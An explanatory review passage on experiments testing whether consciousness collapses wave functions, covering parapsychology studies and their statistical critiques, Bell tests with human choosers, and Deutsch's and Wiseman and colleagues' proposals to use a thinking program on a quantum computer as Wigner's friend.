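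Bierman therefore lengthened the delay to one second and recorded the receiver's brain waves, including the first 300 milliseconds, before awareness is supposed to arise. Students worked in pairs and took turns as sender and receiver. Each run had 120 radioactive decays. One second after each decay, a computer played a beep to the receiver. In a random half of the trials, it flashed a picture at the sender before the beep. Of 32 students, 30 gave usable recordings. Bierman compared the receivers' average responses in the two kinds of trial at ten peaks and found three differences significant at the usual 5% level. Two were at the front and centre of the head, 17 and 41 milliseconds after the beep, and one was at the back, at 212 milliseconds. If the ten comparisons were independent, the probability of three or more such differences occurring by chance would be 0.0115.

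The two early differences were probably not independent. They came from the same electrodes, had the same sign and nearly the same size (about 1.0 and 0.9 microvolts), and were only 24 milliseconds apart, in data from which Bierman had filtered out frequencies above 30 cycles a second. Counting them as one leaves two significant differences out of nine, which chance would produce about 7% of the time. Bierman also ran a cruder test that counts only how many people differed in each direction, and reported an overall probability of 0.0106. But that figure requires a significance threshold of 0.016, which is the p-value of one of the peaks, and with the usual threshold the probability is 0.086.

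The difference at the back of the head is harder to attribute to chance. Its p-value was 0.0005, or 0.005 after correcting for the ten comparisons. However, the trials differed both in whether the computer flashed a picture and in whether anyone saw it. Bierman considered whether ultrasound or electrical noise from the sender's monitor had reached the receiver in the next room, but thought this implausible because the timing was too imprecise to produce a well-defined effect. Flashing the picture with nobody in front of the screen would have been a better check. A later chapter, *Consciousness and Quantum Physics*, reports a replication that added events from a non-quantum source. Whether the sender looked made no difference for either quantum or non-quantum events.

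The formula for $p(r)$ covers unconscious brain waves as well as guesses, so Bierman's changes did not turn the experiment into a test of ordinary collapse. A recent variation with a cat does not test ordinary collapse either. In *Do Cats Collapse the Wave Function?*, Lucido (2025) used patterns of radioactive decay to choose images, which then flashed on a screen too briefly for people to notice. Such images can still speed up or slow a person's reaction to whatever comes next. The experimenter had looked at a third of the images beforehand, a cat had looked at another third, and nobody had looked at the rest. Lucido found that the images the experimenter had seen affected reaction times more than the unseen ones did, but the images the cat had seen did not. If this is a real effect of looking, it departs from the Born rule's statistics, and collapse alone would not explain it.

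### Attention and the double slit

The best-known experiments with people test whether attention can weaken an interference pattern. In *Consciousness and the double-slit interference pattern* (2012), Radin, Michel and colleagues shone a laser through two slits, each 10 micrometres wide and 200 micrometres apart, onto a camera in a sealed box. Participants sat about two metres away in a shielded steel room. A computer voice told them to direct their attention towards the slits and then to relax, in alternating periods of 15 to 30 seconds. They could not see the slits, so they had to imagine them. The researchers suggested mentally blocking one slit or becoming "one with" the apparatus.

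Radin and colleagues measured the ratio of the strength of the fine bands from the two slits to that of the broad pattern from each slit alone, and predicted that it would fall during periods of attention. Over six experiments, with 137 people and 250 sessions, it fell by 4.36 standard errors, a drop expected by chance about six times in a million. They found nothing unusual in another 250 sessions in an empty room. In the first experiment, which had 35 sessions, the ratio fell by 1.56 standard errors, which was not significant by itself.

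The consciousness-collapse view gives no reason to expect such an effect. Nothing at the slits recorded which way a photon went, so the participants' brains never became entangled with its path, and the camera absorbed every photon whether or not the participants were concentrating. Radin and colleagues also had to assume that consciousness is a basic feature of reality and that people can direct it at distant objects through attention. A positive result would be evidence for this mental influence, and someone who accepts Wigner's argument could consistently expect a negative result.

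The evidence for the effect has not held up well. Tremblay (2019), in *Independent re-analysis of alleged mind-matter interaction in double-slit experimental data*, examined a two-year data set and found an error in the original statistical test that made false positives too common. The shifts were in the predicted direction but were not significant. Tremblay's own first analysis also used a flawed test, but according to the journal's *Correction* (2021), the main conclusions survived a new analysis. An earlier re-analysis by the physicist Wolfgang Baer had also found small shifts in the predicted direction, but the measurements varied too much for the shifts to be convincing. Radin, Michel and Delorme (2015) responded to Baer in *Reassessment of an Independent Verification of Psychophysical Interactions*.

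*False-Positive Effect in the Radin Double-Slit Experiment on Observer Consciousness* (Walleczek and von Stillfried, 2019) describes a more controlled study, commissioned by a funder of the original work and carried out by Radin. The researchers fixed the analysis beforehand and kept Radin from knowing which data belonged to which condition. There were 250 sessions with people and 250 "sham" sessions with nobody present, each with 20 trials, or 10,000 trials in all. Each trial had two 30-second periods. In some trials the person concentrated and then relaxed, in some the order was reversed, and in the rest both periods were the same. The light intensity was predicted to be lower during concentration, which gave one prediction for each of the two orders.

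Neither prediction came true in the sessions with people, but one did in the sham sessions (p = 0.021). This false effect was about 0.016%, compared with the 0.001% that earlier work had attributed to consciousness. Individual measurements typically varied by about 0.5% in either direction, some 500 times the 0.001% effect the experimenters were looking for. Walleczek and von Stillfried concluded that the apparatus or the procedure has a hidden bias that could be mistaken for an effect of consciousness.

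In a commentary of the same title, Radin, Wahbeh and colleagues (2020) objected that the study made eight comparisons. Even with pure noise, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is

$$1-0.95^8 \approx 0.34 .$$

Walleczek and von Stillfried (2020), in *Response*, countered that each comparison had its own data and prediction, so no correction was needed. Only two results in the sham sessions could have looked like the predicted effect, so the chance of at least one false positive was $1-0.95^2$, or about 10%. Even at 10%, the false positive is only weak evidence of a hidden bias. But Radin and colleagues' objection does not change the result of the sessions with people, where the predicted effect was absent. Radin and colleagues say a different analysis, of how much the measurements varied, did show an effect. According to Walleczek and von Stillfried, Radin added that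 analysis years after the planned one was complete.

Radin and colleagues also count 28 relevant experiments, 11 of them significant, and put the odds of this happening by chance at less than one in ten million. The calculation assumes that each experiment had only a 5% chance of a false positive. Flexible analysis or a small bias in the equipment would raise that chance, and Radin and colleagues acknowledge that some of the experiments were exploratory. The planned tests have produced weaker results. Walleczek and von Stillfried quote a 2019 replication by Gabriel Guerrer, whose formal experiments "were not statistically significant". For *Observer Influence on Quantum Interference* (2025), Radin sent a custom-made apparatus to each of 47 people with experience in focusing their attention. They watched a signal from one part of an interference pattern while an unwatched part served as a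 control. The combined data supported none of Radin's three preregistered hypotheses, although an unplanned analysis found a gradual decline in interference during observation.

### Do instruments already settle the matter?

In some experiments, interference disappears as soon as a record of a particle's path exists, even if no one reads it. Some critics, including Shan Yu and Danko Nikolić in 2011, have argued that the consciousness-collapse view has therefore already failed, because instruments seem to collapse wave functions with nobody looking. But entanglement with the record is enough to explain the disappearance without collapse, as it was for the electron and its detector.

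Walker, May and colleagues (1988), in *Testing Schrodinger's Paradox with a Michelson Interferometer*, made a similar mistake with real equipment. They split a faint laser beam between two arms and put a fast shutter in each. A radioactive source switched the shutters so that one was always closed when the other was open. Walker and colleagues calculated that if the shutters were in a superposition before anybody looked, the light would form interference bands, and they took their results to exclude such a superposition. But if $|S_1\rangle$ and $|S_2\rangle$ are the shutter settings that leave arm 1 or arm 2 open, a photon that gets through leaves the state

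$$\frac{|S_1\rangle|\text{arm 1}\rangle + |S_2\rangle|\text{arm 2}\rangle}{\sqrt2} .$$

The two settings are perfectly distinguishable, so their overlap is zero and quantum mechanics predicts no bands, with or without a collapse.

The neuroscientist Christof Koch and the physicist Klaus Hepp suggested a subtler case in 2006, in which one of a person's eyes sees Schrödinger's cat while the other sees a rapid series of faces. The faces dominate, so the person is not aware of the cat even though its image reaches the retina. Koch and Hepp thought it unlikely that the cat's fate would stay undecided until the person noticed it. The person will eventually see one definite cat whether or not they are right. Roger Carpenter and Andrew Anderson argued in the same year that a version of the cat experiment rules out collapse by conscious awareness.

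Chalmers and McQueen reply to such arguments that people always find instruments in definite states because people look at them, and that instruments show no interference because they are entangled with their surroundings. Both facts would be expected if only human beings collapsed wave functions. Chalmers and McQueen credit Okon and Sebastián with explaining in 2016 where the more sophisticated versions of the arguments go wrong. In 2017, José Acacio de Barros and Gary Oas also criticized the existing arguments, and claimed that on reasonable assumptions about consciousness nobody can falsify the view that consciousness causes collapse. Their criticism is sound, but their wider claim is too strong if it means that no experiment could falsify the view even in principle. To do so, an experiment would have to reveal interference in the whole chain, including the person, and earlier experiments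 examined only the part before the person.

### Bell tests with people

A Bell test measures pairs of entangled particles at two distant stations. Each station chooses between two settings, $x$ or $x'$ at one and $y$ or $y'$ at the other, and each measurement gives $+1$ or $-1$. If $E(x,y)$ is the average product of the two results for a given pair of settings, the experimenters calculate

$$S = E(x,y)+E(x,y')+E(x',y)-E(x',y') .$$

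If the results depend only on local conditions and the settings are independent of the particles, $S$ cannot exceed 2. Quantum mechanics allows values up to $2\sqrt2\approx2.83$, and experiments in which random-number generators choose the settings agree with its predictions.

In 2017, the physicist Lucien Hardy proposed a Bell test in which people would choose the measurement settings. About 100 people at each of two stations 100 kilometres apart would wear headsets that record brain activity, and the signals would switch the settings. Hardy wanted to know whether the correlation measure $S$ would then drop to 2 or below, within the Bell limit, though he considered this very unlikely. In a related experiment in 2016, around 100,000 people supplied choices for laboratories around the world by playing an online game. The results exceeded the Bell limit, as quantum mechanics predicts. This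 experiment did not carry out Hardy's test, because the participants' choices did not control distant stations in real time.

If $S$ fell only when people chose the measurement settings, one explanation would be that human choices are free and a machine's are not, because a machine's "random" settings might share a hidden cause with the particles. That would be a remarkable discovery about minds, but not necessarily about collapse, because consciousness-collapse models with the Born rule predict the usual correlations whether a person or a machine picks the settings.

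Kent suggests instead having a human observer at each station see the results directly. This version is more closely connected to collapse. In an ordinary collapse theory, a collapse at one station affects the other at once, but in a theory with local collapse, its influence would travel no faster than light. Two results that became definite before the influence arrived could not have the full quantum correlation. Existing Bell tests place their detectors far enough apart to rule out local collapse if detectors cause the collapse. But if results become definite only when people see them, perhaps a tenth of a second later, an influence could travel 30,000 kilometres in the meantime, more than twice the Earth's diameter. Bierman takes conscious experience to need 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, which would raise the distance to between 90,000 and 150,000 kilometres. One observer would therefore have to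 be in space, and the Moon, about 1.3 light-seconds away, would be far enough.

If the correlations weakened when both observers looked at once but returned when one waited a few seconds, that would be strong evidence that observation by a person matters, since the detectors would have done the same thing in both cases. Normal correlations would rule out only local versions of the view. They would not rule out the models based on Pearle's equation, in which collapses act at a distance. Kent gives a 20% chance that there are new physical laws connected with consciousness, but adds that any effects must be very subtle, because known physics describes living creatures well.

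### Interference of a whole person

The direct test is the one that Wigner's story implies. Put the person with the green and blue screen in a perfectly isolated laboratory, with the screen in an equal superposition of the two colours. Let $|G\rangle$ be the state of the whole laboratory after the person has seen green, and $|B\rangle$ its state after the person has seen blue. Without a collapse, the laboratory is in the state

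$$|+\rangle = \frac{|G\rangle+|B\rangle}{\sqrt2} .$$

An outside experimenter then tests whether the laboratory is in exactly this state, as in the joint measurement on the electron and its detector. Without a collapse, the laboratory passes every time. If the person's experience has collapsed the state to $|G\rangle$ or $|B\rangle$, the laboratory passes half the time, so the chance of twenty passes in a row is about one in a million.

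Chalmers and McQueen describe this experiment, but their printed text has a slip. It gives "interference effects are not observed" as the evidence both that humans can collapse wave functions and that they cannot. In the second case it should read "are observed", because interference counts against collapse by the person.

Clear interference after the person had had time to see the colour would refute fast-collapse versions of the view for human beings. It would also count against any other theory in which something as large as a person collapses quickly. Missing interference could have causes other than consciousness, such as a single stray photon that carried information about the colour out of the laboratory, or a collapse that depends on mass. Repeating the experiment with the person under anaesthesia would help test these explanations, because the eyes and parts of the brain would still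 respond to light but the person would presumably not experience it. If interference appeared under anaesthesia and disappeared when the person was awake, with equally good isolation, mass and leaked information would be poor explanations for the difference.

Nobody is close to performing an interference experiment on a person. The heaviest objects shown to interfere are sodium clusters of about 7,000 atoms, and a person has nearly $10^{28}$. A warm body also emits more than $10^{22}$ infrared photons a second. Each can carry away information about what the person saw, so the laboratory would have to contain all of them and the final measurement would have to include them. Physicists usually isolate delicate systems by cooling them, but Chalmers and McQueen note that the necessary temperatures might destroy the biology under test. They think a detailed simulation of a brain on a quantum computer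 might be somewhat more feasible.

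## Tests with an artificial intelligence inside a quantum computer

In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed replacing Wigner's friend with a thinking program on a quantum computer. Its designers would know exactly how it works, could shield it from its surroundings, and could run it backwards. Wiseman, Cavalcanti and Rieffel (2022), in *A “thoughtful” Local Friendliness no-go theorem*, note that Deutsch suggested building the machine from currents in superconductors, which many quantum computers now use. Deutsch meant the experiment to support the many-worlds interpretation, but if the program is conscious, it would also test the view that consciousness causes collapse.

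### Deutsch's reversible observer

The experiment needs a qubit, the program and a notepad, which can be another part of the computer's memory.

1. The qubit starts in the superposition $(|0\rangle+|1\rangle)/\sqrt2$, the program in a ready state $|R\rangle$, and the notepad blank.
2. The program observes the qubit and thinks about the value. If $|Q_0\rangle$ and $|Q_1\rangle$ are its states after finding 0 or 1, the Schrödinger equation gives $(|0\rangle|Q_0\rangle+|1\rangle|Q_1\rangle)/\sqrt2$.
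3. The program writes on the notepad that it has one definite value in mind, without revealing which. The words are the same in both terms, so the notepad does not become entangled with the value.
4. The computer runs the observation backwards but leaves the notepad alone:

$$\frac{|0\rangle|Q_0\rangle+|1\rangle|Q_1\rangle}{\sqrt2}\,|\text{"I know"}\rangle \rightarrow \frac{|0\rangle+|1\rangle}{\sqrt2}\,|R\rangle\,|\text{"I know"}\rangle .$$

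5. An experimenter tests whether the qubit is back in its original superposition.

Without a collapse, the qubit passes the test every time. If the program's experience collapsed the state in step 2, the reversal returns a plain $|0\rangle$ or $|1\rangle$, which passes half the time. Collapse could also be gradual. If the interference between $|Q_0\rangle$ and $|Q_1\rangle$ decays at a rate $\Gamma$ and the program holds its result for a time $T$, the pass rate is

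$$\tfrac12\left(1+e^{-\Gamma T}\right).$$

If a thought lasts one second, a collapse rate of 10 per second, roughly the rate the view requires for people, gives a pass rate of 50.002%. A rate of 0.1 per second gives 95%. The final measurement is on a single qubit, which is far easier than a joint measurement on a whole laboratory.

Deutsch thought the note would settle the interpretation of quantum mechanics, but it would not, because Bohm's theory predicts the same interference with one definite program. Deutsch argued that the program would remember having known just one value, while the interference requires both, so two copies of the program must have existed and later merged.

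Wiseman and colleagues think the note is worthless as evidence. A program really contemplating 0 would probably word its note differently from one contemplating 1, and even one extra comma would record the value on the notepad and destroy the interference. The program therefore has to fix the exact wording beforehand, so the note is no longer evidence of what it was thinking.

The program could check its own memory and write a note saying "yes" if it finds either value and "no" if it finds neither. The note would at least show that the observation had not failed, but it could not show that there was only one result. By linearity, the program writes "yes" in both terms of the superposition, just as Wigner's friend does when asked about the flash. Evidence bearing on the consciousness-collapse view would therefore have to come from the qubit rather than the note.

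### Local Friendliness

Interpreting the interference in Deutsch's experiment requires quantum mechanics. Bong, Utreras-Alarcón and colleagues (2019) avoided this requirement in *Testing the reality of Wigner's friend's observations* by combining Wigner's friend with a Bell test. Their version has two friends, but one is enough for the main argument.

Charlie, in a sealed laboratory, and Bob, far away, each receive one of two entangled particles. Charlie always makes the same measurement on his particle and gets a result $c$ of $+1$ or $-1$. Alice, outside the laboratory, then chooses between two settings. With setting $x$ she asks Charlie for his result and records it as her own. With setting $x'$ she reverses everything that happened in the laboratory, erasing $c$, and then measures the particle herself in a different way. Bob chooses between settings $y$ and $y'$.

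Bong and colleagues make three assumptions, which they jointly call Local Friendliness:

- **Absoluteness of observed events.** Charlie's result is a single fact for everybody, even in runs where Alice later erases it.
- **No superdeterminism.** Alice's and Bob's choices are uncorrelated with anything that happened earlier, including $c$.
- **Locality.** A choice at one station does not change the probabilities at the other.

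These assumptions limit the same quantity $S$ as in an ordinary Bell test. Consider only the runs with one particular value of $c$. Let $B$ and $B'$ be Bob's average results for his two settings, and let $A$ be Alice's average when she reverses the laboratory. When she asks Charlie, her result is $c$, so

$$E(x,y)+E(x,y') = c\,(B+B') \le |B+B'| .$$

When she reverses the laboratory, the averages limit how strongly her results and Bob's can be correlated. Two quantities that are always $+1$ or $-1$ cannot agree every time if their averages differ, and the exact limits are $E(x',y)\le 1-|A-B|$ and $E(x',y')\ge |A+B'|-1$. Therefore

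$$E(x',y)-E(x',y') \le 2-|A-B|-|A+B'| \le 2-|B+B'| .$$

Adding the two lines gives $S\le2$. The choices do not affect how often each value of $c$ occurs, so the limit also holds for all the runs together.

Bell's theorem needs a stronger assumption, for example that even measurements nobody makes have predetermined results. In this theorem, the only hidden fact is one that Charlie actually observed. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality*, a 2026 restatement of this theorem, describes it as equal to Bell's in rigour.

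Quantum mechanics predicts that $S$ can reach 2.83, because Alice's reversal restores the entanglement between Charlie's particle and Bob's. If Charlie's experience gradually collapses the state, then with the settings that would otherwise give 2.83,

$$S=\sqrt2\left(1+e^{-\Gamma T}\right).$$

$S$ exceeds 2 only if $\Gamma T$ is below 0.88. If a friend held a result for one second and still produced a violation, its collapse rate would be below 0.88 per second. A person-like rate of 10 per second would reduce $S$ to 1.41.

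Bong and colleagues also carried out a small version with photons, in which a photon's path served as the "friend" measuring its polarisation. An optical element sent the photon one way or the other depending on its polarisation, so the path recorded the result, and recombining the paths erased the record. Alice and Bob each had three settings, because with three, some results break Bell's limit but remain compatible with Local Friendliness. The measured results violated the Local Friendliness limits too. Bong and colleagues called this a proof of principle, since hardly anyone thinks that a photon's path is an observer. For the consciousness-collapse view, the experiment only confirms that a path, which has no experiences, does not collapse a polarisation.

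### A friend that thinks

Wiseman and colleagues wanted an experiment that would convince more people, so they replaced the vague idea of an observer with a system that has thoughts. Their "thoughtful" theorem says that six assumptions cannot all be true:

1. **Local Agency.** A random choice by an experimenter is uncorrelated with relevant events outside its future light cone, the region that light from the choice could reach. This combines locality and no superdeterminism. Bohm's theory denies it.
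2. **Physical Supervenience.** A thought depends on physical events in a brain or processor, within a limited region of space and time. One version of many worlds, which adds non-physical minds, denies this.
3. **Ego Absolutism.** My communicable thoughts are real without qualification, and not merely real for me or in one branch of the wave function. Everett's interpretation denies this.
4. **Friendliness.** If a system independently displays cognitive ability at least equal to mine, the thoughts it communicates are as real as mine. Spontaneous-collapse theories deny this, for a reason connected with error correction.
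5. **Human-Level Artificial Intelligence.** A digital computer can run a program with human-level intelligence. Penrose denies this.
6. **Universal Quantum Computing.** Very large and very fast quantum computers are physically possible. Wiseman and colleagues say that theories on which thinking causes collapse deny this.

The program, called Quall-E, takes Charlie's place. It first talks to people until they accept it as an intellectual equal. During this stage it runs in ordinary definite states, so its computer does not need to maintain any superposition. Then it observes its qubit and sends Alice a message. She either reads the message or returns it unread. If she returns it unread, the computer can reverse both the program's thinking and the sending of the message.

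The theorem doesn't require the experiment to be practical, but Wiseman and colleagues estimate the computing resources it would need. They start with a program that needs $10^{15}$ bits of memory and $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations a second. Each operation takes about $10^4$ elementary logic steps, so a second of thought takes $10^{19}$ steps. Doing many of them in parallel leaves $10^{11}$ successive steps. A reversible computer can't discard information, and the simplest way to ensure this is to write the output of every step to a new bit, which takes about $10^{19}$ bits. Moving data around the machine multiplies the number of successive steps by about a thousand, to $10^{14}$.

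The computer would need about $3\times10^{19}$ logical qubits, meaning qubits protected by error correction. At roughly a thousand physical qubits for each, that is $3\times10^{22}$. A protected step takes 189 microseconds, so one second of human thought would take

$$10^{14}\times1.89\times10^{-4}\ \text{s} \approx 1.9\times10^{10}\ \text{s} \approx 600\ \text{years}.$$

Wiseman and colleagues suggest that better hardware and error correction could make the program $10^4$ to $10^6$ times faster, and that exploiting its structure could make it another $10^3$ to $10^4$ times faster. If both improvements reached the top of their ranges, the program would run at human speed. A smaller program would also help. They estimate that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, needs only about $10^{12}$ operations a second to write as fast as a person.

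Artificial intelligence has advanced greatly since that estimate, and the quantum computer is now the bottleneck. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem*, a review from October 2026, still describes the experiment as science fiction for the foreseeable future.

A test of collapse could be easier than a test of Local Friendliness in one respect, because it does not require a distant observer. Local Friendliness requires that no signal pass between Bob and the program while it thinks, so Bob must be about a light-second away for a one-second thought and hundreds of light-years away for a 600-year thought. Deutsch's original experiment has no Bob, so the program can think arbitrarily slowly. If the collapse rate does not depend on the speed of thought, slower thought makes the test more sensitive, because $T$ is longer.

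The experiment also raises ethical questions. A program that people accept as an equal might object to losing a second of its life, or fear that reversal would destroy it and create a replacement. Wiseman and colleagues say that the program would have to consent, and that it may need to be able to withdraw during any run.

### Which assumption the consciousness-collapse view denies

Wiseman and colleagues argue that Chalmers and McQueen's model would stop a quantum computer from holding a superposition of $|Q_0\rangle$ and $|Q_1\rangle$. A large, fast quantum computer could easily produce this state if it worked as designed. Since Chalmers and McQueen accept that artificial intelligence can reach human level, Wiseman and colleagues conclude that the two must deny Universal Quantum Computing.

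That follows only if the program is conscious when it runs on a quantum computer. Someone who thinks it isn't conscious can expect the computer to work perfectly and deny Friendliness instead. On this view, Quall-E reasons and talks like a person, but no experience ever makes its result definite. The consciousness-collapse view alone does not determine which assumption to give up, because it does not specify which machines are conscious.

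Much therefore depends on whether the theorem should be about thought or consciousness. Wiseman and colleagues chose "thoughts" to avoid disputes over what consciousness is and whether a machine has it. Kent (2023), in *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness*, objects that this choice undermines their own case. They defend Ego Absolutism by appealing to Descartes, who could doubt everything except his own thinking, but that certainty applies only to conscious thoughts. People also have unconscious thoughts and can even communicate them, as when patients with "blindsight" respond correctly to objects they say they cannot see. Descartes's argument does not show that this kind of information processing has a single, absolute result.

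Kent therefore suggests including "conscious thoughts" in the assumptions and requiring the program to be persuasively honest as well as intelligent. This adds another reason to doubt the new version of Friendliness, because a good theory of consciousness might imply that an intelligent program has no experiences. Kent concludes that the experiment cannot be truly persuasive until there is a theory of consciousness supported by evidence.

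In the version of their paper that followed Kent's note, Wiseman and colleagues still refuse to equate thoughts with conscious thoughts. They say this would make Friendliness less plausible, or less well defined, for some scientists and philosophers. Their choice is reasonable for a theorem meant to make physicists of every school give something up. But Kent is right when the aim is to test the consciousness-collapse view, because that view makes no prediction about an unconscious thinker.

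Kent also finds a gap in the proof. After the observation, there could be two Charlies in the laboratory, one who saw 0 and one who saw 1, with only one remaining after Alice's measurement. Each Charlie's thoughts would be absolutely real, but there would be no single earlier result for Alice's answer to match. The step that sets her result equal to $c$ would then fail, and the limit on $S$ would no longer follow. Closing the gap requires the further assumption that a person has at most one successor at any time.

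Chalmers and McQueen dismissed the idea of two temporary subjects in a superposition as extravagant, but Kent thinks it should be taken seriously. Jones and Müller (2024), in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, argue that similar puzzles arise without quantum mechanics whenever someone duplicates an agent, because "my thoughts" becomes ambiguous. This matters more in practice for machines than for people, because programs are easy to copy. If a conscious program produces $S$ above 2 after holding its result for a second, its superposition did not collapse quickly, which counts against a fast-collapse view whether the superposition contained one subject or two.

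### The friends built so far

Experimenters have started with very simple friends on existing quantum computers. Zeng, Labib and Russo (2024), in *Towards violations of Local Friendliness with quantum computers*, used a group of entangled qubits as the friend, Charlie. When Charlie "observes" a qubit, the computer copies that qubit's 0 or 1 to every qubit in the group, which produces a GHZ state.

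They rate such friends by "branch factor", which is the number of elementary operations needed to make the friend's two states interfere, minus the number needed to tell them apart. For $n$ qubits in a GHZ state, flipping them all takes $n$ operations and distinguishing all 0s from all 1s takes one, so the branch factor is $n-1$. The photon experiment had a branch factor of 0. Zeng and colleagues reached 16, which corresponds to 17 qubits.

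The researchers hope to continue with larger friends. If violations stopped at some branch factor, that could be evidence of a collapse, but noise can also stop them. If each two-qubit gate has a 1% chance of scrambling the state, the violation disappears after about 34 gates, since $2.83\times0.99^{34}\approx2.01$. If the chance is 0.1%, it disappears after about 350 gates.

Noise also makes it harder to know what a violation means, because some runs may not contain the intended friend. Suppose the measured value is 2.5 and Charlie was prepared correctly in 80% of the runs. In the worst case the other runs contributed the largest conceivable value, 4, so the correct runs averaged at least $(2.5-0.2\times4)/0.8\approx2.13$, which is still a violation. Zeng and colleagues use a stricter rule and ask for correct preparation with a probability of 93.66%. (That number fits a measured value of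 2.38. For the maximum of 2.83, their rule gives 86%.)

A large GHZ state still does nothing with what it has "seen". Laux and Cavalcanti (2026), in *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers*, therefore built friends that act on their observations:

- The reflex agent stores a result and switches a two-state device on if the result is 1.
- The guessing agent uses one result to predict the next, after a known change to the qubit.
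- The betting agent uses the first result to decide how much to stake on the second, and takes the money from a "wallet" made of two qubits.

All of them violated the Local Friendliness limit on the IBM processor ibm_marrakesh. Laux and Cavalcanti also calculate how much misreading the test can tolerate. If Alice misreads Charlie's record in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases, the limit rises from 2 to $2+4\varepsilon$, so a misreading rate above 21% would make a violation impossible.

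These agents are far from being minds, and Laux and Cavalcanti do not claim that they are. Each has a few qubits of memory and follows a fixed rule. The betting agent does not calculate the odds, because the experimenters worked out its stakes in advance. By contrast, Wiseman and colleagues' program would need more than $10^{19}$ protected qubits.

The experiments would provide little evidence about collapse even if the agents had some slight conscious experience. A circuit of this size runs in microseconds on superconducting hardware. At a human-like rate of 10 collapses per second, interference would fall by about 0.005% in five microseconds, far too little to detect. A useful test needs a friend that might be conscious and that holds its result for a substantial fraction of a second.

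Emily Adlam, Kelvin McQueen and Mordecai Waegell argued in 2025 that agency cannot be purely quantum, which would be a more basic obstacle to these tests. An agent must build a model of the world, use it to compare possible actions, and reliably carry out the best one. The first two tasks require copying information, but the no-cloning theorem forbids copying an unknown quantum state. A device that copies $|0\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$ correctly turns $(|0\rangle+|1\rangle)/\sqrt2$ into $(|00\rangle+|11\rangle)/\sqrt2$, an entangled pair rather than two copies of the superposition. Linearity makes the third task difficult. They conclude that a quantum computer cannot simulate an agent without substantial classical resources.

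The argument is convincing for an agent that would have to copy and compare superpositions themselves. But Deutsch's program is an ordinary one that copies only 0s and 1s, which the device above can also do. In each term of the superposition, the program models, compares and acts as it would on a laptop. The classical feature it needs is a fixed set of definite logical states, which a quantum computer can supply without decoherence. The reversal would fail if agency also required real decoherence, but the no-cloning theorem does not show that agency requires it.

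### If the interference survives, and if it vanishes

Suppose someone eventually runs Deutsch's experiment with a program as intelligent as a person, and the qubit passes every time. A believer in fast collapse then has to either deny that the program was conscious or give up the view. The result refutes the combination of two claims, that experiences quickly collapse superpositions and that running the right program is enough to have experiences. Anyone who holds the second claim, which is a computational theory of mind, has to give up fast collapse.

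The result need not trouble a supporter of IIT, because IIT attributes consciousness to hardware. Kent points out that, according to IIT, every conscious network has an unconscious functional equivalent. For example, a network with loops that runs for a thousand steps can be replaced by a thousand layers of units, each layer passing its output to the next. The layered network produces the same outputs but lacks the loops that gave the original its $\Phi$.

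The reversible program in Wiseman and colleagues' estimate has much the same layout, since each step writes its output to a fresh bit. Under IIT, the simplest way to make a mind reversible might therefore make it unconscious. Chalmers and McQueen suggest simulating a brain on a quantum computer, but under IIT a simulated brain also need not have human-like experience.

If the qubit passes only half the time, the obvious explanation is a fault. Wiseman and colleagues' estimate implies about $10^{33}$ places in a single run where a logical error could occur, and one unrepaired error that leaks the result to the surroundings is enough to destroy the interference.

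To rule this out, experimenters could run a control program on the same computer. It would spread the qubit's value through as many qubits, using as many gates, but would do no thinking. If only the thinking program lost its interference, on several kinds of hardware, that would support a computational version of the consciousness-collapse view. Experimenters could distinguish this version from an IIT version by rewiring the qubits while keeping the program the same, as in the tests on small circuits. Only the IIT version predicts that this would change the result.

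### Could error correction hide a collapse?

Wiseman and colleagues say that error correction would repair the rare, random and local collapses of spontaneous-collapse theories. The program could then remain in a superposition of two thoughts, and nothing in the physics would make either one the real result. They therefore list these theories as denying Friendliness.

Whether this also applies to a collapse caused by consciousness depends on what collapses. A three-qubit code shows the difference. Write $|\pm\rangle=(|0\rangle\pm|1\rangle)/\sqrt2$, and store one logical qubit as

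$$\alpha|{+}{+}{+}\rangle+\beta|{-}{-}{-}\rangle .$$

Suppose that a collapse forces the first physical qubit to be 0. Both $|+\rangle$ and $|-\rangle$ contain $|0\rangle$ with the same amplitude, so the state becomes

$$|0\rangle\left(\alpha|{+}{+}\rangle+\beta|{-}{-}\rangle\right).$$

The stored amplitudes are intact. The computer then checks whether the first qubit has the same sign as the other two, without learning what the sign is. Half the time the signs differ, and the computer flips the first qubit's sign. The original state returns whether or not a flip was needed.

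If the law instead acts on the whole pattern, because the pattern encodes what the program is thinking, the state collapses to $|{+}{+}{+}\rangle$ or to $|{-}{-}{-}\rangle$. All three signs agree, so the check detects no error and the superposition is permanently lost.

Larger codes protect against every kind of disturbance to a few qubits, but like smaller codes, they do not protect against a collapse of the pattern. On a computational theory of mind, the thought belongs to that pattern. Error correction would not hide the collapse or record it, so the only sign would be the missing interference at the end.

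If consciousness depends on the hardware, as IIT holds, collapse could act on individual physical qubits, and error correction could hide it very well. At 10 collapses per second and a million rounds of correction per second, each qubit would undergo one collapse in 100,000 rounds. Common codes can tolerate roughly one error in 100. Wiseman and colleagues assume a machine with about one error in 10,000, so the collapses would raise the error rate recorded in the repair log by about a tenth. But the consciousness-collapse view requires collapse to leave the program with a single result, and under this law the program would keep both results in superposition however often its qubits collapsed.

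## Could an ordinary digital computer collapse a wave function?

Connect the electron's detector to an ordinary computer instead of showing it to a person. If $|M_a\rangle$ and $|M_b\rangle$ are the computer's states after it registers one reading or the other, the Schrödinger equation gives

$$\alpha|a\rangle|D_a\rangle|M_a\rangle + \beta|b\rangle|D_b\rangle|M_b\rangle .$$

On the consciousness-collapse view, the computer ends this superposition if it is conscious and if $|M_a\rangle$ and $|M_b\rangle$ involve different experiences. If it has no experiences, the superposition lasts until somebody reads the screen. The view does not determine which happens. Chalmers and McQueen meant it to be compatible with many theories of consciousness, and those theories differ on whether computers are conscious.

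### What each theory of consciousness implies

| Theory of consciousness | What makes a system conscious | Can an ordinary computer collapse a wave function? |
|---|---|---|
| Computational functionalism | Performing the right computation | Yes, if it runs the right program |
| Biological naturalism | Being a living thing of the right kind | No |
| IIT | The physical cause-and-effect structure | Not as a whole, but small parts of it might |
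| Materialist threshold on Φ | Having a Φ above some fixed value | Only if some part of the hardware exceeds that value |

According to computational functionalism, the hardware does not matter. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that the relevant "software" could even be a virtual machine, as long as it reproduces the computation and causal organisation of a conscious system. A laptop running a complete simulation of a brain would then collapse the electron's state, however slowly it ran.

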